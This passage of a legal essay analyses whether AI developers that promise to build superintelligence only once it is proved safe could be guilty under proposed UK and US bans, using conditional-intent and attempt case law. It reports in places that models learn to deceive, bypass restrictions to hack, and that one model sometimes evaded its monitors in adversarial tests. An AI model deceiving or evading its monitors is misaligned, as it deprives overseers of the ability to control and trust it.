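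Neither summary specifies whether the crime requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness. If the statute didn't either, a federal court would normally presume that Congress meant to require some guilty state of mind. A developer that had finished a superintelligence would find it hard to deny knowing what it had built. Before the system was finished, prosecutors would probably rely on the attempt provision, and an attempt ordinarily requires intent to commit the crime. Alder's decision to build after certification would satisfy that requirement under *Holloway*, unless the court accepted that Alder's condition removed the harm Congress meant to prevent.

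Alder's lawyers could cite Casar, one of the sponsors, who said that he wants nobody to build AI "too powerful for humans to control". A system proved controllable would not fit that description. But Casar also warned about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans", which remains a danger even if its owner controls it perfectly. Sanders mentioned threats to democratic institutions and the financial system, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

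The bill's structure hurts Alder's argument more than the speeches do. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before releasing a system to the public. The sponsors therefore know how to make permission depend on safety, but they did so only for advanced AI, not for superintelligence. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from frontier systems, the most advanced models, but it would supervise the destruction of a superintelligence. A court reading these provisions together would probably conclude that Congress objected to superintelligence existing at all, and reject Alder's argument.

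The bill calls its ban permanent, but some of its supporters sound less absolute. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is compatible with lifting it one day.

The American bill, like the British one, covers work well short of superintelligence. It would ban AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Casar said the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A developer's promise not to build superintelligence without proof of safety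 does not affect whether its current models can deceive users.

A company's state of mind could still matter, because developers do not always choose these traits. A model may learn to deceive people even though nobody trained it to. If the offence required purpose, the company would not be guilty of creating that trait. If the offence required only knowledge that the model had the trait, the company would have to act as soon as its tests revealed it. Under strict liability, the company would be guilty even if it had not yet run the tests.

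### Prohibitions that can end

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 is a public appeal, so it defines no offences or mental element. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. A legislature that enacted those two conditions would show that it objected to superintelligence only until they were met.

This would give the conditional developer a better argument under the Model Penal Code than either bill does, but the developer's usual promise would still be too narrow. A certificate from Alder's auditors is not scientific agreement, and it doesn't show whether the public wants the system. Alder could claim to have removed the harm only if it adopted both of the statement's conditions.

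Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published their draft agreement in November 2025. Its restrictions would end once the catastrophic risks were gone, so of the proposed bans, its aim is the closest to the conditional developer's.

Yet a safety promise would make the least difference here. The agreement would bind governments, and their limits on training would apply whatever a company intended. No one would have to prove the company's purpose, so a court would not have to decide whether the safety condition negated it. The promise would matter only if a government added its own offence based on purpose.

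The table shows how the four proposals apply to a conditional developer that will build superintelligence once its own auditors are satisfied, and to a company that will do no work towards it until the law allows.

| | UK bill | US bill | 2025 statement | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Damage to national security by a system able to defeat or evade the state | Loss of control, misuse and threats to democracy | Superintelligence that is unproven or unwanted | Catastrophe from building too early |
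| Mental element | Intention or recklessness | Absent from the sponsors' summaries; attempts ordinarily require intent | None, as it is not a law | None needed for limits on training |
| End of the ban | Only by repeal | Only by repeal | Scientific agreement and public support | When development can proceed without catastrophic risk |
| Builds once its auditors are satisfied | Guilty if the "safe" system could still defeat the state; current work may be an offence anyway | Probably guilty of an attempt once it has taken real steps | Would break a law on these terms if it built before both conditions were met | In breach if it exceeds a limit, whatever it promised |
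| Does no work on it until the law allows | Not guilty of intentional development | Not guilty of an attempt | Complies | Complies, if its other work stays within the limits |

### Waiting for the law or for one's own satisfaction

Suppose two more companies, Dogwood and Elm, say they will wait. Dogwood will build a superintelligence when the law permits it, and Elm will build one when its own safety committee is satisfied.

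The difference matters if Elm's committee is satisfied while the ban is still in force. Elm plans to go ahead in that case, and would commit the crime by doing so. Its directors may be right that their system is safe, and may believe that Parliament would agree if it understood the evidence, but they still intend to build while the law forbids it. Dogwood intends to build only if Parliament lifts the ban.

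Dogwood's case also doesn't depend on what the legislature feared. Elm has to persuade a court that the ban was aimed at danger, because Elm's condition removes only danger. A legislature that has lifted its ban no longer regards building superintelligence as a crime, whether it was originally concerned about safety, private power or the existence of the technology. Dogwood's condition resembles consent in the rape example, because the planned act would no longer be the crime once the condition was met.

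Dogwood's promise covers building a superintelligence but not preparing to build one. Section 7(1)(a) of the British draft forbids present work designed to facilitate a superintelligence, even if the superintelligence would be lawful by the time it was finished. Similarly, an American who distilled whiskey during Prohibition to sell after repeal was breaking the law, even if the planned sale would have been legal. Dogwood could be guilty under the British bill if it spends the years before repeal perfecting its training methods so that it can start building as soon as the ban ends, so it needs to postpone that work too.

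How much Dogwood gives up by promising to wait for permission depends on the law. Under the American bill, the promise is, for business purposes, close to promising never to build, because Congress would have to repeal a ban it called permanent. Dogwood could still lobby for repeal without committing any offence. Under a law modelled on the 2025 statement, Dogwood would be waiting for something the legislature expected might happen, and investors would find the promise much easier to accept.

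### Where the bills stand and what critics say

Neither bill has good prospects. On the day Sobel presented his, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it, although it was considering narrower measures on national security risks. Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because they lack government support and parliamentary time.

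When its sponsors unveiled the American bill, it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times. President Trump had told the United Nations the day before that "we will only encourage superintelligence", so he would presumably veto it. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

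Critics have focused on how much the bans would cover. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI systems already in use have the traits that the American bill would forbid. The sponsors' release supports this objection, describing AI models that have bypassed restrictions to hack into computers, created new viruses and automated AI research. A cautious developer might therefore be breaking the law by selling its existing products, even if it had ruled out building superintelligence.

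That objection is serious for a ban on precursor traits, especially if the offence did not depend on the developer's state of mind, but weaker for the ban on superintelligence itself. Legislators often forbid an early step because the last one would be disastrous, as with possessing explosives. They could answer much of the criticism by giving companies time to remove the traits from existing models, or by punishing only those that knew about the traits and did nothing.

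Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. A developer might give the same reason for abandoning its own safety condition when a foreign rival comes close. Both bills would direct their governments to seek a worldwide ban, but neither would suspend the domestic ban in the meantime. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

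In response to developers who would rather rely on their own promises, Casar said that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reported. An airline may sincerely refuse to fly unsafe aircraft, but a regulator must still certify its planes.

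## Who decides that a system is safe, and whether it can be known before building

A developer's promise to wait for proof of safety before building superintelligence means little until somebody settles what the proof must show and who has to accept it. Nobody has yet produced such proof. Aircraft regulators can test a prototype before certifying it and can learn from decades of accident reports, but there is no prototype of a superintelligence to test.

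The defence under section 2.02(6) of the Model Penal Code depends on what counts as "proved safe". A condition negates the forbidden purpose only if the harm cannot occur once the condition is met, and a company could satisfy some versions of "proved safe" even though most of the harm could still occur.

### What "safe" can mean

A superintelligence could be safe because it cannot do harm, because it can but will not, or because people keep it contained. Similarly, a tenant whose lease allows only a safe dog might say that his dog has no teeth, that it has teeth but never bites, or that it bites but lives behind a high fence.

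Of these, inability best supports the defence. If a ban exists to prevent loss of control, a system that has no means of resisting the people in charge of it cannot cause that harm. But inability is hard to combine with superintelligence, because a system that outperforms people at computer security, persuasion and long-range planning has the skills to evade them. A developer that insists on inability may have set a condition that no superintelligence can meet.

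Leading developers do not claim that the models they sell now lack dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, given the right tools and access, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI justifies the release by pointing to the model's behaviour and the protections around it.

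Researchers call the second meaning, "can but will not", alignment, which means training a system so that it reliably acts as people intend. Proving alignment means predicting how the system will behave in every situation it meets, including those no tester thought of. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". By that reasoning, if a legislature banned superintelligence to keep people in control, a proof of alignment might not remove the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

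Containment prevents the harm only as long as the barriers hold and the owner maintains them. A company might prove that nothing can get out of its laboratory, but days later a thief could copy the model or a new chief executive could connect it to the internet. A developer relying on containment would have to promise to maintain it for the life of the system, and to destroy the system if it could no longer do so. Even then, a court would have to ask how well barriers designed by people would hold against a system better than people at finding gaps in them.

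OpenAI relies on different kinds of safety at different stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains that during training, when alignment is less certain, the company depends more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments that restrict what a model can reach. Alignment matters more once people outside the research team start using the model. This is sensible engineering, but a developer that promises to build superintelligence only if it is safe, without specifying which kind of safety it means, can meet that condition with whichever kind it happens to have.

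The word "proved" is also open to interpretation. Engineers in dangerous industries write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases in much the same way, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as interchangeable with posing no unacceptable risk. A developer with a good safety case has therefore shown that the remaining risk is acceptable in one setting, and would need another argument for a different setting. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

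### Having to build the thing in order to test it

Most tests of an AI model involve questioning it or watching it work, so engineers cannot run them until the model has been trained. If that is also true of superintelligence, a developer has to create one before it can test whether it is safe. The safety condition then determines only whether the developer releases the system, keeps it in the laboratory or deletes it. A developer who plans to test for safety this way intends to build superintelligence, even if it would keep the system only if it proved safe.

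Such a company would be guilty of the model offence even if its directors were sincere. They might never have noticed that the condition they thought applied to building actually applied to selling.

Some company rules start from a finished or nearly finished model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its formal process for assessing the gravest risks to models deployed externally, and only in some cases to those used internally. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, applies earlier. It requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release, if a model reaches the most serious level of capability, called Critical. Because this requirement takes effect only when a model has reached that level, a similar rule for superintelligence would not apply until the superintelligence existed.

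OpenAI met this difficulty on a smaller scale in 2026. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff had limited use of a new model designed for long tasks, and saw kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. OpenAI explains that an evaluation is most useful when it matches the variety and length of the tasks a model will do in use, which the company learned partly by letting the model do them. Failures in an office assistant cause some trouble and embarrassment, but the failures needed to improve tests of a superintelligence might be the ones those tests were supposed to prevent.

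### What a developer could learn beforehand

The developer can reasonably reply that engineers often show that something is safe before they build it. A bridge builder calculates the loads before pouring concrete. Evidence about a superintelligence's safety might similarly come from theory, from smaller systems, or from training in stages.

A theory would let engineers work out from a design how the finished system would behave, so they could prove it safe before building it. But nobody fully knows what a larger model will be able to do until somebody trains it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A theory of safe superintelligence would have to predict that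 complexity.

Smaller systems are a more practical source of evidence, and developers already use them. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and tests to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). So at least one developer thinks it can learn something relevant before the main run, and has delayed the run to do so.

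The weakness of this evidence is that a small system may behave well only because it is unable to misbehave. Alignment could carry over to a stronger system and inability would not, but tests of the small system could give the same results in either case.

Training in stages narrows the gap between the system engineers test and the one they build next. The developer trains for a while, stops, tests, and continues only if the results are good enough. OpenAI's November proposal would make this an industry standard, with developers demonstrating sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The idea builds on a 22 November essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

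OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. Engineers can measure perplexity throughout training, so they can tell when a model is approaching an agreed limit. But nobody knows which perplexity, if any, corresponds to superintelligence.

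Tests at one stage of AI development should be a fair guide to the next if abilities grow gradually. But if abilities grow in jumps, a model could pass every test at one stage and become quite different at the next.

Staged training still improves the developer's legal position. A company that will stop short of superintelligence unless the evidence satisfies it has put a real condition on creating the system, so a prosecutor can no longer say that only the release was conditional. The dispute then returns to whether the condition removes the harm. A jury could test the company's claim by asking what result would have stopped it and whether it could have obtained that result before the system existed. If the company has no answer, its condition applies only to release. A company that has an answer but misjudges which stage is the last before superintelligence may create the system by accident,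 and under the Model Penal Code the charge that fits is recklessness.

### What developers could show in 2026

None of the safety documents that OpenAI published in the autumn of 2026 claims a proof of the kind the conditional developer promises.

OpenAI says in its safety overview for Astra that the model is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. This is useful evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show how much misaligned behaviour remains, so it cannot establish that Astra is safe. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade its monitors in adversarial tests.

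In its September post on safety cases, OpenAI proposes a higher standard than a comparison. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which implies that it does not have them yet.

The post also does not fully solve the problem of establishing safety before a system is built. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model already trained on a vast amount of text, so the documentation would come too late for anyone worried about that earlier training. It would not cover the later stages either, because the guidelines exclude the use of models inside and outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

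OpenAI's training safety guidelines call for evidence on alignment training, containment and live monitoring, according to a Chinese-language report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. This evidence can show that a model will probably behave safely, or that containment and monitoring will probably stop it if it doesn't, but not that the model is incapable of harm.

By mid-November OpenAI had begun using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. But it added that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a sensible check on barriers meant for those models, but much weaker evidence about barriers meant for a far more capable system.

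Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that nobody can reduce risks to precisely zero but that the right choices can make them very small. On that view, a developer that required proof beyond any doubt would never build superintelligence, so any developer that does build it will be relying on a test that could be wrong.

### An illustration with invented error rates

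The inputs to such a test matter more than people tend to assume, and its error rate matters less. The figures here are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose that half of all candidate designs for a superintelligence are safe, and that a test passes 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. Of 100 candidates, 50 are safe and 45 of those pass. The other 50 are unsafe, and 5 of those pass. So 50 designs pass in all, and 5 of them, or 10%, are unsafe. In symbols, where *s* is the share of candidates that are safe:

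P(unsafe, given a pass) = 0.1(1 − *s*) / [0.1(1 − *s*) + 0.9*s*]

If half of all designs are safe (*s* = 0.5), then 0.05 / 0.50, or 10%, of those that pass the test are unsafe. If one in ten is safe, the test passes 9 safe designs and 9 unsafe ones out of every 100, so half of those that pass are unsafe. If one in a hundred is safe, about 92% of those that pass are unsafe. The test is equally accurate in all three cases. A developer that announces its test catches nine in ten unsafe systems has therefore said very little about the system it will build, unless it also knows how common safe designs are.

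A developer would have trouble learning even how often its safety test is wrong. Doctors can measure a medical test's error rate by following up with patients, but the equivalent here would be following up on a set of superintelligences, some safe and some not, before building the first one. Developers would have to estimate the error rate from weaker systems, and like other evidence from those systems, the estimate might not hold for a superintelligence.

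On a strict reading of section 2.02(6), a company that knew of a 10% chance of harm and built the system anyway would have reduced the harm without negating it.

Suppose five developers consider the same unsafe design. Each runs its own test, with errors independent of the others', and builds if the design passes. Each has a 0.9 chance of correctly rejecting the design. The chance that all five reject it is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the chance that at least one builds an unsafe superintelligence is about 41%. Yet each developer could truthfully tell a jury that it ran only a 10% risk.

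Real tests would not be independent, because developers read the same research, hire one another's staff and use many of the same evaluations. They may also share a blind spot, since a system that behaved well only during tests might pass all five. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested. If the five tests always gave the same result, the chance that somebody builds would fall from 41% to 10%, but if one company built, all five would.

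Correlation has the opposite effect when a design must pass every test. If a single developer's design had to pass five independent tests, they would let through one unsafe design in 100,000, but would also reject about 41% of safe ones. If the five tests always gave the same result, they would be no better than one.

The table shows what happens to the unsafe design under different arrangements. In the last one, a regulator runs a single test, independent of the developers' tests, and nobody may build without passing it.

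| Who tests the unsafe design | Chance that somebody builds it |
|---|---|
| One developer | 10% |
| Five developers, independent tests | about 41% |
| Five developers, tests that always agree | 10% |
| Five developers with independent tests, plus a regulator with a veto | about 4% |

The regulator in this example has no better test than the companies do. It still reduces the danger because its refusal binds all five, whereas one company's refusal leaves the other four free to build the design.

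Courts apply the law of conditional intent to one defendant at a time, so they would overlook this combined risk. A court that asked only whether each company's condition made its own project safer could answer yes for all five. But a legislature that had calculated the combined risk might have banned superintelligence to stop several companies from each taking a chance, and a company's own test does not remove that harm.

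### When the developer is the judge

At present, developers mostly judge for themselves whether their systems are safe. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards for deploying its most capable models. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

The newer training guidelines are stricter. A member of another team writes a report looking for flaws in the safety case, as 卜 describes, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a research head or vice-president, a head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Giving each reviewer a veto is like requiring the design to pass every test, so it should block more unsafe runs than a majority vote would. However, the reviewers work for the same company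 and read the same file, so they are likely to miss the same things.

The company also decides what happens when the evidence is unclear. A developer who promises to build superintelligence only if it proves safe has a reason to wait when in doubt, but under promises like Amodei's and OpenAI's, work continues while the leadership is unsure. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". OpenAI says it will slow or stop work if continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk.

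Amodei was writing about AI in general. But if a developer aiming at superintelligence put its condition in that form, a prosecutor could say that its plan had no safety condition at all. The developer would have a plan to build and a circumstance that would make it stop, like the burglar who would turn back if he found a baby in the kitchen.

Even the stricter promise is weaker when the company itself judges whether the system is safe. Elm, the company with its own safety committee, has in effect resolved to build when that committee is persuaded. The committee can be persuaded because the system is safe, or because money is running out and the chairman is tired of waiting. Its standard can also slip without anyone breaking the promise. The directors may begin by requiring proof that the system cannot do harm, find that nobody can supply it, settle for evidence that the system will not do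 harm, and end up relying on the laboratory's security to contain it. At each stage they could honestly say that they were waiting for proof of safety. To decide what Elm intended, a jury would have to guess which kind of proof the directors would have accepted in the end.

### Outside judges, with and without a veto

Outsiders had started to examine OpenAI's models by the end of 2026. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will put a team of six inside the company for four months. It will test claims including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that the models have not tried to do so during internal use. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a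 finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

These terms would make a developer's claims more believable, but as thezvi reports them, they provide for publication and don't give Apollo the power to stop a training run. An assessor can also check only what its time and access allow. In October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems but said they had not verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

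An industry body would be a step further from developers judging themselves. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set one up by early 2027, with the working title Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If its members agreed to be bound by a single verdict, they would no longer each be taking a separate risk. But an authority that answers to three companies that want to build might be slow to tell them all to stop.

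According to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei has proposed laws requiring government-approved tests and outside audits that could block the deployment of unsafe systems. The laws would also bar companies from training more capable systems until they meet matching safety standards. The audits would come after a system was built, but the training limit would apply before, so only that limit bears on whether safety can be known before building. Experts quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* think the proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and Casar responded by repeating his call for a ban.

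A developer that will build only if such a body approves has given up the power to decide that its own evidence is good enough. Jurors could read the body's published standard instead of having to imagine what the directors might one day find convincing. Unlike Elm's condition, this developer's would also remove the harm done when only the developer has assessed a danger.

The developer must not be able to replace the outside judge. Alder will build once auditors certify its design, and it chooses the auditors. If it can dismiss a firm that rejects the design and hire another, an unsafe design has a 41% chance of being certified by at least one of five independent auditors, given the error rates used above. A prosecutor would want to know what Alder's directors planned to do after the first refusal. If they planned to keep hiring auditors until one certified the design, Alder was itself deciding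 whether the design was safe.

An official body that judges safety could also be wrong, because it would face the same shortage of evidence as the companies, and a government afraid of falling behind a rival might pressure it to approve. Judging a system safe also doesn't settle whether anyone should build it. OpenAI writes that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and a legislature can make that decision by passing a permanent ban.

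## Whether work done before safety is proved is already a crime

The conditional developer may spend ten years doing research, buying chips and training models before there is a proof of safety. Its condition applies to the last step, creating a superintelligence. If the earlier work is already a crime, the developer will have committed it even if it never takes that step.

How prosecutors could charge the earlier work depends on how the ban is drafted. Under the model offence, a company that does this work with the forbidden purpose commits the full crime. A simpler ban might forbid only creating a superintelligence, so prosecutors who wanted to act before one existed would have to charge an attempt or a conspiracy.

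### Attempt and conspiracy

To be guilty of attempt under section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code (reprinted in full by Judge Boudin in *United States v. Doyon*, 1999), a person must have the state of mind that the intended crime requires and take a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in that crime. The step must strongly corroborate the criminal purpose, but it need not come close to completing the crime. The Code's examples include lying in wait for a victim, scouting the planned location, and possessing materials that have no lawful use in the circumstances.

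Laurier Doyon owed his cocaine suppliers for three ounces, and they would not sell him more until he paid. He told one of them by telephone that he wanted at least four ounces and preferably ten, then drove to their hotel with cash to settle the debt. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, thought the case was close but upheld his conviction for attempting to possess cocaine with intent to distribute it. Paying the debt removed an express obstacle to a purchase he had already specified. Judge Boudin contrasted this with a person who travels from New York to San Francisco with a general wish to rob some bank there, at some time and by some means, which might not be an attempt even though the journey is long and expensive.

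Under section 5.03, two or more people are guilty of conspiracy if they agree to commit a crime with the purpose of promoting or facilitating it. Except for the most serious felonies, one of them must also take a step, even a minor one, to carry out the agreement. A conspiracy to build superintelligence could therefore begin at a board meeting, before the engineers had started work.

The English offence of conspiracy works similarly. It covers robbers who will go ahead only if no police are around. As Storey and Lidbury note in *Conspiracy encouraging assisting crime*, the test assumes that the parties carry out their agreement in accordance with their intentions. A court trying a conditional developer would assume that safety had been proved and ask whether what the directors intended to do next was a crime.

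People can form a conspiracy years before the planned crime. When the Law Commission consulted on reform, the Criminal Bar Association and several academics argued that this gap in time calls for the most stringent fault requirements. The Commission agreed that the requirements should be stringent but disagreed about how stringent. If a company is planning ten years ahead, the gap is a good reason to insist on clear evidence that its directors have agreed to build superintelligence.

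The exception for harm-negating conditions also applies to attempt and conspiracy, because both require a purpose. A developer that can rely on it has little need of another defence to these charges. The cases are harder when a developer can't rely on it, perhaps because the legislature objected to any superintelligence, even a safe one.

### Marijuana at three cents a kilogram

In early 1986 an undercover agent offered a drug broker named Jay Dworken about 53,000 pounds of marijuana that did not exist. Dworken brought possible buyers to Portland, Maine. One of them, Steven Rogove, looked at a sample, rejected a price of $360 a pound and offered $320. He kept bargaining by telephone and agreed to put down half a million dollars, but he would not bring the money to Maine, and the deal collapsed. A jury acquitted everyone of conspiracy but convicted Dworken, Rogove and another buyer of attempted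 possession with intent to distribute.

Rogove argued on appeal that he would have bought only on his own terms. In *United States v. Dworken*, Judge Coffin (1988) replied that every unfinished crime depends on conditions, and held that a defendant is liable if he "reasonably believed that the conditions would obtain". Rogove had good reason to expect a deal. Coffin thought that if Rogove had been willing to pay only three cents a kilogram, he should not be liable, even if he did in some sense intend to buy, because there would have been virtually no chance of a deal.

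Three years earlier, in *United States v. Anello*, Judge Breyer (1985) had applied a similar rule to conspiracy. David Root came to Bangor, Maine, to look at marijuana, and jurors could infer that he had agreed to buy it if the quality was good enough. He apparently complained that it smelled musty, but he stayed in town. Breyer held that a conditional agreement like this was enough for conspiracy, at least if the buyer believes the condition is likely to be met.

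Likelihood matters more in these rulings than in the arson case, where Judge Posner treated it only as evidence of whether the agreement was real. But the rulings don't settle how likely the condition must be. A company that puts the chance of ever proving superintelligence safe at 30% does not believe its condition will be met, so it is not guilty under Coffin's main test. His footnote about the absurdly low price, however, would excuse only a defendant whose condition had virtually no chance of being met.

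The footnote is probably the better guide, because he justified it by saying that such a defendant poses no real danger. A company with a three in ten chance of going on to build something the legislature has banned does pose a real danger. Section 2.02(6) is harsher still because it ignores likelihood, as Katyal complains.

*Dworken* creates another difficulty for developers. Rogove haggled to get his own condition met, and the court treated the haggling as strong evidence that he wanted the deal. A company that will build superintelligence once it has proof of safety is also trying to meet its own condition when it does safety research. However, Coffin found little or no innocent explanation for the haggling, while there are several for safety research.

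Other federal courts have been more lenient. In *United States v. Joyce* (1982), Joyce flew to St Louis with $22,000 to buy cocaine but kept his money when the seller refused to open the package. The Eighth Circuit held that he had not attempted to possess the drug, because he had stopped before a necessary step. A developer that refuses to begin the final training run without proof of safety is in much the same position. Coffin disagreed with the decision because he thought Joyce had plainly tried to buy cocaine.

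There may be no conspiracy if a buyer and seller never settle their terms. In *United States v. Melchor-Lopez*, a heroin dealer was able and willing to sell if the other side met his conditions, but each side insisted on terms the other would not accept. The Ninth Circuit found that they had only agreed to negotiate. This ruling would help two companies that had discussed a joint superintelligence project and failed to agree on a safety standard, but not a single board that had already voted to build once its own standard was met.

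### Bombs and a peace initiative

*R v O'Hadhmaill* (1996) concerns explosives held in readiness. Feilim O'Hadhmaill, a lecturer and admitted member of the IRA, came to England from Dublin in January 1994, and police arrested him the next month. According to The Irish Times' *Irish lecturer convicted of bomb plot loses appeal*, his car contained 17 kg of Semtex, two booby-trap bombs, a pistol, and detonators and timers for 17 more bombs. Cigarette papers in his wallet listed 274 possible targets. At his trial, he claimed that he was going to store the explosives in woods near his home and did not intend to use them, because a peace initiative was under way. The jury convicted him of conspiracy to cause explosions, and he received 25 years.

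The IRA called its ceasefire in August 1994 (The Irish Times, *Resumption of armed struggle has not been a success from the IRA's point of view*), six months after O'Hadhmaill was arrested. Lawyers cite his case as one about bombs made during a ceasefire for use if it ended, which does not fit those dates. If his intent was conditional, the condition was more likely that the peace initiative would fail.

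The press report of the appeal does not mention conditional intent either. O'Hadhmaill's barrister argued that the trial judge should have allowed a lesser charge of possessing explosives, because the jurors may have convicted him for fear that he would otherwise go free. The Lord Chief Justice dismissed the appeal and said he would give his reasons later. The claim that the court accepted a conditional agreement as a conspiracy therefore rests on later legal commentary, which makes the case weaker authority than *Dworken* or *Podolsky*.

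Even on the usual account, most conditional developers differ from O'Hadhmaill in two ways. Their materials have many lawful uses, unlike his, which had none. Their condition is also meant to ensure that nobody comes to harm, whereas his bombs would have killed people if the peace had failed.

The parallel is much closer for a company that would abandon its safety condition if a rival broke a similar promise. The company is observing a truce with its competitors and keeping everything ready in case it fails. If the truce fails, the company will build a superintelligence that nobody has proved safe.

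### Research, chips, automation and training

The conditional developer does mainly four kinds of work before it has proof of safety. The purpose of each depends partly on what the company has decided, so it helps to compare Alder, whose directors have resolved to build once auditors certify the design, with Birch, whose directors have put off the decision.

The first activity is alignment research. Whether it is done at Birch or at a university that will never build a superintelligence, its purpose is to find out whether one could be safe, not to create one.

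At Alder, the same research has the further purpose of removing the only obstacle to building a superintelligence, the lack of proof that it is safe. Doyon similarly removed an obstacle by paying his debt. Alder's board resolution makes the prosecution's task easier because, as Coffin explained, where there is separate evidence of a criminal design, the steps need only support that evidence, not prove the design on their own.

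Alder's best reply is that Doyon knew how much he owed and how many ounces he wanted, while nobody knows what research would prove a superintelligence safe. Early theoretical work is therefore more like the aimless trip to San Francisco, and preparing a finished design for the auditors is more like the drive to the hotel.

Alder's employees may not share its purpose. Section 5.01(3) also covers conduct "designed to aid another" to commit a crime, and under the definitions reprinted by Open Casebook, "designed" means purposely. A researcher who knows that Alder will use her results to build superintelligence, but who works only to make today's models safer, does not have the purpose of helping Alder build it.

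Buying computing capacity usually has some other purpose, such as serving customers. AI chips are not specially made for an unlawful use, so having them is not one of the Code's examples of a substantial step. Boudin also warned against treating lawful acts as attempts too readily, because that may catch people who would have decided not to commit the crime.

The details of a purchase can still reveal what the company intends. If Alder rents 95% of a data centre to other firms and would recover its costs without ever training a superintelligence, the purchase is weak evidence that it plans to train one. The evidence is much stronger if the chips are to arrive on the day the auditors sign the certificate and Alder has no other use for them. A clause cancelling the order if the auditors refuse would help to show that Alder's condition was genuine, but it would also show that the chips were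 for training a superintelligence.

A company may automate AI research to save on salaries, speed up its safety work or reach superintelligence sooner, and one system might do all three. The British draft bill would make most such automation an offence whatever its purpose. Under the Code, prosecutors would need to show which result the company wanted.

Automation also raises a problem that the other activities do not, because a condition on the last step only works if somebody takes that step. Under section 5.01(1)(b), a person can be guilty of attempt by doing something in the belief that it will cause the forbidden result "without further conduct on his part", as when someone posts a parcel bomb.

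Suppose Alder starts a system that designs and trains its own successors, and believes that the system will produce a superintelligence if left running. Under a ban on creating superintelligence that did not itself require purpose, Alder would arguably be guilty of attempt as soon as it started the system, even if its policy was to wait for proof of safety. Merely suspecting that the system might produce a superintelligence would not be enough. Alder could make its intent conditional again by programming the system to stop before each new model and letting it continue only with that proof.

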